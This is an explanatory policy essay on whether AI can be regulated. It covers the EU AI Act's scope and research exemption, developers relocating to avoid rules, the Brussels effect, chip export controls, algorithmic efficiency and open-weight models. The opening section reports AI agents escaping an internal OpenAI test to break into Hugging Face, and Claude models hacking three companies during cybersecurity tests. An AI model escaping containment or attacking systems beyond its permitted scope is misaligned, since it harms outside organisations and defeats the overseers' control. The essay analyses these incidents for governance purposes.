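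The AI Act also lets the Commission classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent, so a developer cannot be sure of escaping the rules by stopping just short of the threshold. A provider could challenge the classification in court, perhaps for years, but the Act would still apply to the clear cases in the meantime.

### When a test escapes the laboratory

A current dispute in the EU concerns another part of the Act's scope. In July 2026 AI agents escaped from an internal OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful, unreleased model. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI,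 Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that a person who did the same would have committed several crimes. But hacking laws generally require intent, which makes rules about harmful uses hard to apply here.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this means temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. Nobody planned the escapes as trials of that kind. The Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and said it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was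 "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Act amended if the exemption covers such incidents.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written before the incidents, proposes a way to reconcile the relevant provisions. On its reading, the Act covers AI that a company uses internally, unless the company built and uses it solely for scientific research, but does not cover testing before internal use begins. The Act would then cover the unreleased OpenAI model only if staff were already using it for other work. This matters because an internal research model "had the broadest confirmed role" in the incident, according to the OpenAI report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident but may not require reports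 of future ones.

The AI Act's research exemptions may be too narrow as well as too broad. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that in many cases the exemptions do not fit how AI researchers work.

The Commission is going ahead despite the uncertainty. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, judged them insufficient and formally requested more, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal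 research, and that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The companies may still win on the exemption, but legislators could close the gap with an amendment. Pistillo notes that SB 53 already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of their frontier models.

### Banning what does not exist

Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, is the hardest kind of AI to define. In the Persuasion essay *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, opposes a proposed treaty against it, arguing that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Taken literally, this is false, because European states signed a protocol in 1998 that bans the cloning of human beings, although nobody had cloned one.

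Kaplan also argues, more convincingly, that no clear test separates a superintelligent system from current ones, or research that leads to superintelligence from other advanced AI research. Everyone, by contrast, would know what a human clone was. He concludes that an effective ban on superintelligence would have to stop all related research and take the leading models off the market.

Schuett likewise doubts that anyone can define general intelligence precisely enough for a law. He suggests defining abilities that could lead to it, such as recursive self-improvement, which he describes as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". That wording would cover almost any program that learns from experience. A workable ban would need a cruder proxy, such as a cap on training compute. The cap would forbid some harmless projects, and regulators would have to lower it as developers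 learned to build equally capable systems with less compute.

People who think superintelligence could kill everyone may accept those drawbacks, but people who share Kaplan's view of the risk will not. They disagree about whether the ban is worth its drawbacks, since a compute cap is easy enough to write down. For more modest goals, such as disclosure, testing and incident reporting, the difficulty of defining AI is a drafting problem. If a law covers a few models too many, it creates some extra paperwork, and a regulator can correct the scope later. Vagueness does more damage in a criminal statute, because a court may refuse to enforce a law that people cannot understand well enough to obey.

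## Will developers simply move to where the rules are lax?

Even a well-drafted rule binds only the companies a government can reach. Many people expect AI developers to escape strict rules by moving somewhere with weaker ones. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or restructuring an activity so that a stricter rule no longer applies. UNU's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares today's trade in code and computation to early maritime trade, in which merchants avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles down the coast.

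The argument that developers will move to avoid regulation looks stronger for AI than for most industries, because moving a file of model weights abroad is much easier than moving a steelworks. Some governments would also welcome the developers that others drive away. A strict country could then lose the industry and still face the risks.

### Comply, evade or leave

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, model arbitrage as a game with three steps. First, a government regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still supplying customers in the original country. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to cover activity abroad, and the companies choose again.

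Google Books is one of their examples of evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where the fair use doctrine protected it from copyright claims. Europeans could use the website, but EU copyright law did not apply to the scanning.

Governments have often responded by extending their laws to cover activity abroad. After a US appeals court held that Microsoft did not have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American investigators demand data from US companies wherever the servers are. American and European competition authorities also began to prosecute foreign cartels that raised domestic prices.

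Lancieri and colleagues think digital products are unusually easy to supply from abroad, but that evasion is still relatively rare, partly because companies know governments can respond in this way. However, Google and Meta have pulled services out of several countries, including China, Spain and Canada, rather than comply with local rules.

### Where a firm sits and where it sells

Whether developers can escape a rule by moving depends largely on what the rule applies to. Some rules apply to companies because of where they are based. In 2026, for example, the US government restricted foreign access to American frontier models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), this stretched existing doctrine, under which foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export. Other rules apply to whatever a company sells in a country, as toy safety standards do.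 The EU's AI Act works mainly this way, covering companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based.

Suppose a developer earns €2 billion a year in a market, and a new rule would cost it €200 million a year. If the rule applies only to developers with their head office there, moving abroad saves the whole €200 million each year. At a discount rate of 10%, that permanent saving is worth €2 billion today, so moving is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

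If the rule applies to sales, the developer gains nothing by moving its head office. It would still owe the €200 million, plus the cost of the move. It could avoid the rule only by leaving the market and giving up the €1.8 billion a year that remains after compliance.

The result changes in a small market. A developer that earns €100 million a year in a country would leave if it had to spend €200 million to stay. Small countries can reduce this risk by copying the rules of a large market, because a developer that already complies with those rules has little extra to pay.

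A government also has less influence over a developer that gives its model away. The law can still apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, covers services offered to people in the EU whether or not they pay. But a developer that earns nothing from downloads loses little by withdrawing its model from a market. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models grants no rights to people and companies based in the EU, yet anyone there can get a copy from somebody else, so the EU is still exposed to the models.

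Foreign governments have even more trouble regulating a model that a company uses only for its own research, because the company never sells it. They can put pressure on the company only if it sells something else in their market and their law covers internal use. This is why the scope of the AI Act's research exemption matters so much in the Commission's dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Races to the bottom, and some repairs

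If companies move to escape rules, governments may compete for them by weakening those rules. Economists have looked for such a race to the bottom in pollution control. Early studies found few signs that factories moved to "pollution havens", partly because controlling pollution was a small share of most firms' costs. Later research found some movement. Rema Hanna estimated in 2010 that amendments to the US Clean Air Act led affected American multinationals to increase their foreign output by 9%. However, the heavily regulated firms did not favour developing countries, where one would expect to find the havens.

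Tax havens are much better evidence for the argument. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimate that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens. They also report that the average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018. Profits are easier to move than factories, because a company can assign a patent to a subsidiary in Bermuda without moving its engineers.

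In 2021, more than 130 governments agreed to counter tax havens with a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals. If a subsidiary in a haven pays 5%, the parent company's home country can collect the other 10%. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can, so moving the head office to a haven no longer helps.

But the United States objected to other countries taxing its companies in this way and threatened to retaliate. In January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from both top-up taxes, though these groups still owe any minimum tax a country charges on profits made there. Most leading AI developers are also American, and their government could defend them against foreign AI rules in the same way.

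Shipping offers a more encouraging precedent. On the high seas a ship is mainly subject to the law of the country where its owner registers it, and many owners choose "flag of convenience" countries such as Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports.

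Inspectors check these ships against international safety and pollution standards and can detain those that fail. They also publish a ranking of flags and inspect ships with low-ranked flags more often, which gives owners a reason to choose a better one. Liberia now ranks well. Owners can still register wherever they like, but their ships must meet the standards to trade in Europe. The system does little about ships that avoid strict ports, such as many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil in breach of sanctions.

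### The pull of large markets

Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California set stricter limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them so they could sell cars in the state. Other states later adopted California's standards.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described the Brussels effect, in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide because following a single standard is cheaper. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, she has documented it in fields including environmental standards, competition policy and data protection. Apple, for example, recently gave its iPhones USB-C ports worldwide after the EU required them.

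Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, analyse when a company that stays in the EU will sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere too. In simplified form, it will do so if

L + V < D

where L is the revenue it would lose abroad because some customers prefer the non-compliant version, V is the extra running cost of compliance abroad, and D is the cost of developing and maintaining a second version. If L is €50 million, V is €20 million and D is €100 million, a single version saves the company €30 million.

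The cost of making a separate version for the EU depends on how early in development it has to diverge from the version sold elsewhere. A developer can easily show a notice only to European users, but training a separate model for them is expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the AI Act to affect products outside the EU in some areas, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

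Later writers are more doubtful. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmented rules with occasional cooperation, because governments consider AI too important to let foreigners regulate it.

This is a weaker objection to governance than it may seem, because a rule can work in its own market without spreading to others. If a developer sells a compliant model in Europe and a different one elsewhere, Europeans still get the protection the law was written to provide. The Brussels effect matters more for harms that cross borders, since a criminal could use the version sold elsewhere to attack a European hospital.

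Some critics of EU regulation also assume that companies cannot easily avoid it. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the export of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" and says that foreign companies and governments feel compelled to follow them. The rules may well be bad for poorer countries, but companies would hardly feel compelled to follow them if they could escape them by moving.

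### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, but the GDPR applied because it was serving people there. OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. The Garante's notice *ChatGPT* (2023) gave the company until 30 April to improve transparency, respect users' rights and establish a legal basis for training on their data.

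ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, as Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*. OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy and created a way for people to have false information about them erased. It had also added a form that let all European users, not just Italians, keep their chats out of its training data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Italy's demands had therefore changed the service for users across Europe, a small example of the Brussels effect.

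Italian revenue alone can hardly explain why OpenAI complied. ThePrint reported that when the Garante later fined the company €15 million, OpenAI complained that the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, which implies revenue of little more than €750,000. OpenAI probably cared more about future growth and the risk that other European regulators would follow Italy.

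An Italian court overturned the fine because OpenAI's legal location in Europe had changed. Under the GDPR, a company's lead regulator is the authority of the EU country where it has its main or only establishment. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* reports that OpenAI had incorporated an Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian block, and that the Irish authority formally recognised it as the company's European establishment in February 2024. The Garante continued its own case and imposed the fine that November.

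In March 2026 a judge at the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the decision. She held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland, because the Garante had not reached a final decision when the Irish authority took over. She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The fine had been Europe's only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

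Nothing in the judgment suggests that OpenAI set up the subsidiary to avoid the fine. But companies do have an incentive to choose their regulator. Lancieri and colleagues argue that Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and that other EU countries bore some of the costs. The Irish authority has imposed more in GDPR fines than any other, but the advocacy group noyb says the authority has collected only 0.6% of those against major companies, as PPC Land notes. The EU avoided this problem for general-purpose AI models by giving the Commission itself the power to enforce the rules on them.

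### Late arrivals and threats to leave

Developers can also withhold a product for a while, which costs them less than leaving a market for good. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reports that 11% of them reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. The main regulatory cause was the GDPR. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but warned that this could change once the Commission started enforcing it.

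These figures show that strict rules disadvantage European users. But developers released nearly nine in ten models in the EU without delay, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers are generally fleeing regulation.

It is hard to tell how many of the delays were necessary. The companies that delayed products said they were being prudent, while many European policymakers suspected them of trying to undermine the rules, according to the think tank CEPA. Google launched AI Overviews, its AI-written answers to searches, in the United States in May 2024 but kept them out of the EU until March 2025, when it introduced them in several member countries.

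In California, companies have gained more from threatening to leave than from leaving. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a safety bill for large models, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. Lancieri and colleagues attribute the veto to pressure from technology companies, which appealed to the race for innovation.

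A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that relies mostly on disclosure. Its thresholds are based on compute and revenue, so moving a head office to Texas would not take a company below them. No leading developer appears to have left California because of the law.

This is only weak evidence that developers would put up with a strict law, because SB 53 is a light burden and they would face similar duties elsewhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state laws and foreign laws increasingly share a baseline that includes a published safety framework and an assessment of dangerous capabilities. The more governments adopt that baseline, the less a developer can gain by moving.

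### The EU's power over its market

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

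For some companies, the power to restrict a model matters more than the fines. If the developer in the earlier example has worldwide sales of €5 billion, the maximum fine is €150 million, which is less than the €200 million it would spend on compliance in a year. It might therefore prefer to risk the fine, but losing the market would cost it €1.8 billion a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, replied to the Commission's formal requests for information about the escaped AI agents. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU, according to people quoted in a Bloomberg article that Stanciuc summarises. As of early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies.

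The Commission can obtain answers much more easily than it can exclude a leading model from Europe. Exclusion would take the model away from European businesses that rely on it, and the US government might retaliate, as it threatened to do over tax. Developers who doubt that the Commission would go that far have less reason to comply.

### When relocation defeats a rule

Moving can defeat a rule under any of the following conditions:

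- The rule attaches to something that a company can move for less than the cost of complying, such as a head office or the place where it trains a model, and the government does not extend the rule.
- The company earns less in the market than compliance would cost, perhaps because it gives its model away.
- The company does not sell the model at all, and people in the regulating country can still suffer harm from it.
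- The government is unwilling to exclude the company's products, or the company's home government forces it to back down.

The AI Act still contains an example of the first condition. Developers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. A developer may therefore have reason to train its models elsewhere, much as Google scanned its books in America.

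Relocation is a poor argument against rules on disclosure, testing or incident reporting for commercial models in a market the size of the EU, provided that the rules apply to any model sold there and the government enforces them. It is a better argument against one country's attempt to stop the development of a dangerous model, because a developer could train the model in a more permissive country and never sell it in the strict one. People in the strict country would still be exposed to a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen made with the model's help. A ban on development therefore has to apply where developers work, which for frontier models mostly means the United States and China. The US government could also make it harder for a developer to leave by requiring an export licence to send its model weights abroad.

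## Do cheaper computing and copied models put AI beyond control?

An export licence for model weights is useful only while a few companies have weights worth controlling, and many people doubt that this can last. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, more developers will be able to train a model that only a large company can afford today. Anyone who has a finished model can also copy it at almost no cost. On this view, a government will lose control of the technology even if it controls the leading developers, because the technology will spread beyond them.

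Computing power depends on chips, which take years of investment to produce, while a finished model is just a file that can be copied. A government may therefore be able to restrict computing power even if it can't stop models from spreading.

### A few factories and large sites

A handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all high-end AI chips. These factories rely on a few suppliers of high-bandwidth memory and on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers it much easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find chips already sold.

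The United States has used this bottleneck since October 2022 to restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that these controls depend on officials knowing who uses a chip after its sale and noticing when a buyer in a third country passes it on. Officials would also have to stop Chinese companies from renting equivalent chips through the cloud or combining weaker ones. The controls themselves give officials no way to do any of this.

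The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought roughly 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though its range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The US government has also loosened the controls itself. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Such sales weaken the controls, but because the government chose to allow them, they don't show that the controls were unenforceable.

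### How far behind is Huawei?

China's own chipmakers could eventually make the controls pointless. Huawei is the largest of them. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate that one of Huawei's main sites, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then inferred the chips from Huawei's sales. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

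Huawei's total output is further behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, and think export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Memory is the main bottleneck for now. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's chips are also not about to spread around the world. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has postponed its global launch because it cannot meet Chinese demand.

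Other Chinese companies are improving their chips too. Iluvatar CoreX says its Tiangai 300 beats the H200 on selected metrics, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). But good chips do little to close the gap if their makers can't produce enough of them.

A site far smaller than Colossus 2 can still train a very large model. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training runs typically achieve around 40% of that. If the whole Horinger site were used to train a single model, the run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about five weeks. Because of export controls, China has trained fewer large models than it otherwise could have, and probably trained them later, but it can still train models large enough that regulators consider them worth watching.

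A developer could also spread one training run over several smaller sites. Both leading companies and small groups publish research on how to do this efficiently. Distributed training mainly threatens rules that apply only to large sites. It is less of a threat to controls on chip supply, because the developer still needs about as many chips in total.

### The same ability for less compute

Even with perfect control over chips, the same chips could be used to train more capable AI every year as training methods improved. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If the yearly factor is r, a tenfold reduction takes 1/log₁₀(r) years. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ after 2.1 years at the low estimate, or 0.6 years at the high one.

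The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from 2012 to 2023. The high figure comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a blog post about models released between 2023 and 2025. Its author tracked the smallest amount of compute that had been enough to reach each level of performance on a set of benchmarks. That amount fell by a weighted average factor of 57 a year, with a median of 16. The factors for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000, which critics took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The author's best guess for the following year was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI puts the factor at about six.

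Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An H100, a data-centre chip, can perform about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year of training. The table shows how long it would take before one H100 could train a model with a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Time until one H100 could do it in a year |
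|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 8.2 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 16× | 0.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 2.2 years |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that better methods help small training runs less than large ones, contrary to the assumption behind the last column. Earlier work had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed recent innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much compute each had saved. Together with others described in the literature, these innovations accounted for a less than 100-fold gain at small scales.

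Much of the rest came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, which most current language models use. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target but 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. The experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, so the conclusions about large models are extrapolations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had judged such effects of scale negligible, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the newer evidence conclusive. If the newer evidence is right, people with one chip will have to wait longer than the table suggests.

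Another reason to doubt the highest estimates is that followers catch up quickly partly because they can train on the outputs of stronger models, and because somebody has already shown that the result is possible. Under an effective cap on training compute, there would be no new leaders to learn from. Followers could still copy the models that existed when the cap began, but after that their progress would probably be slower than 60-fold a year. Regulators would then not have to lower the cap as often.

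### Leaders benefit too

More efficient training also helps the developers who are already ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance for everyone, including the leaders.

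Suppose a small developer has 1% of a leader's compute, and the compute needed for any given ability falls sixfold each year. The small developer will match the leader's current model in about 2.6 years. By then the leader can use the same improvements to train a model that would have needed 100 times its current compute, so the leader will be as far ahead as before.

In practice, leading AI developers have often increased their advantage by spending more. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leading developers also share less of what they learn than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but said almost nothing about those of GPT-4.

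So a government can require safety tests at a few large developers and expect most new dangers to appear there first, though there are exceptions. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. Specialised biological tools like this could help someone design a weapon while staying far below a compute threshold.

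The leaders' advantage also does little to stop others from eventually reaching a fixed level of ability. A model capable enough to help someone make a pathogen will be just as dangerous when the leaders' models are far more capable. On some tasks the lead itself disappears, because there is little left to improve. For example, computers have recognised more than 99% of handwritten digits correctly since the early 2000s, and more compute makes hardly any difference.

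### Files that nobody can recall

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte. An Nvidia B200 chip has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them can hold one of these models. The server's owner can run only a few copies at a reasonable speed, far fewer than a large company can, but one copy is enough for some crimes.

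When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of its means of preventing misuse. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and run private copies that nobody else can observe.

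Governments can restrict closed models more easily than open ones, as the US showed in 2026. It banned access to Anthropic's Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model because it feared that people would use them for cyberattacks. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June, according to Lawfare. Such an order would not stop people from using weights they have already downloaded. Yet the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

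Barnett adds that a developer can't prove it has deleted a model, even one it never released. Ordinary training puts copies on many machines and saves intermediate versions, and someone inside the company could have taken a copy before any inspector arrived. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

The difficulty of proving that every copy of a model has been deleted matters less to a regulator than to a rival government. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete algorithms it had developed from users' photos without proper consent. A regulator can rely on such orders because it can punish a company that lies about complying, and employees may report the lie. A rival government has neither advantage and would have to assume that copies survived. Barnett therefore thinks a treaty against dangerous models would have to stop developers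 from training them in the first place.

### A lead of a few months

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how long it takes open-weight models to match the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at around three months. For the first months of 2026 the lag was four months, or eight points on Epoch's capabilities index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In one AISI test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months before it. CAISI, the US government's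 centre for testing AI, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Public benchmarks may overstate the ability of open models, since developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones.

Powerful models also run on ever cheaper equipment. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because small models are often tuned to particular benchmarks. The price of a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

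These lags come from a period when several companies freely released strong models, so they don't show how quickly others would have caught up if those companies had kept their weights private. Most of the leading open-weight models come from a few Chinese developers. Each needed thousands of chips and could decide not to publish its next model, and the Chinese government could also forbid publication.

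### Which losses are permanent?

Barnett asks which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. He assumes a strict system in which states ban training above a compute threshold, gather chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the threshold ineffective. He then lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint and rates how easily they could reverse each one.

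| Reversibility | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of models that can operate autonomously |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
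| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; states' refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

Barnett rates three of his five political pathways as reversible, although people who call AI ungovernable often point to politics. Governments that refuse inspections today could accept them after a serious accident. The discovery of a more efficient training method can't be reversed in the same way, because nobody can make researchers forget it.

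He therefore wants governments to take some fairly cheap precautions now: find out where existing chips are, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and encourage small customers to rent chips through the cloud instead of buying them. He argues that these steps would keep restraint possible without committing anyone to it.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction and favours halting its development. His ratings are his own judgements, and some depend on how dangerous he expects models to become. He acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and takes this as a reason to act early. The same uncertainty also means that nobody can show it is too late.

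Barnett's pathways matter much less for modest regulatory goals. He says that comprehensive monitoring of training may not be relevant to rules based on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety measures. For example, a court can hold a hospital liable for a faulty diagnostic model no matter how many other people have a copy.

### When encryption was a munition

Opponents of controls on AI often cite an earlier attempt to stop software from spreading. For most of the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Companies could easily get permission only for weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher used spare computers to break a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight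 days.

Strong encryption spread anyway. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. Because the rules did not cover printed books, supporters later published PGP's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The government gave up most of the controls in January 2000.

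The controls had some effect while they lasted. Many foreign customers of American companies used weak encryption for years, which presumably helped US intelligence agencies. But the controls also did lasting harm. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick browsers into using them.

Released weights are like PGP in that prosecuting whoever published them does not bring them back. But a developer still needs thousands of chips from a small group of suppliers to build a new frontier model. With encryption, a competent programmer could write a strong program from published mathematics and run it on an ordinary computer, so the government had no company like ASML to pressure.

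Another difference between the two technologies is that people using an encryption method nobody can break don't need a better one, whereas an AI model copied today will soon be well behind the frontier. That helps defenders who have newer models, provided they can defend against the harm in question.

*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that policymakers should ask whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. The encryption controls mostly decided who could use encryption easily, and they denied people a tool for protecting themselves. Limits on AI models could have the same drawback, since defenders use the models to find weaknesses in their own software.

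### Stop the spread or prepare for it?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should stop trying to keep AI out of the wrong hands. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. This means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever has the technology. They consider non-proliferation "infeasible and likely counterproductive", according to the Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

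*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that non-proliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. The whole policy fails if one developer publishes a dangerous model or one thief steals it. Resilience relies on many separate defences, so it can withstand the failure of any one. For example, a bank can check unusual payments and a software company can fix its flaws faster, whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or no model.

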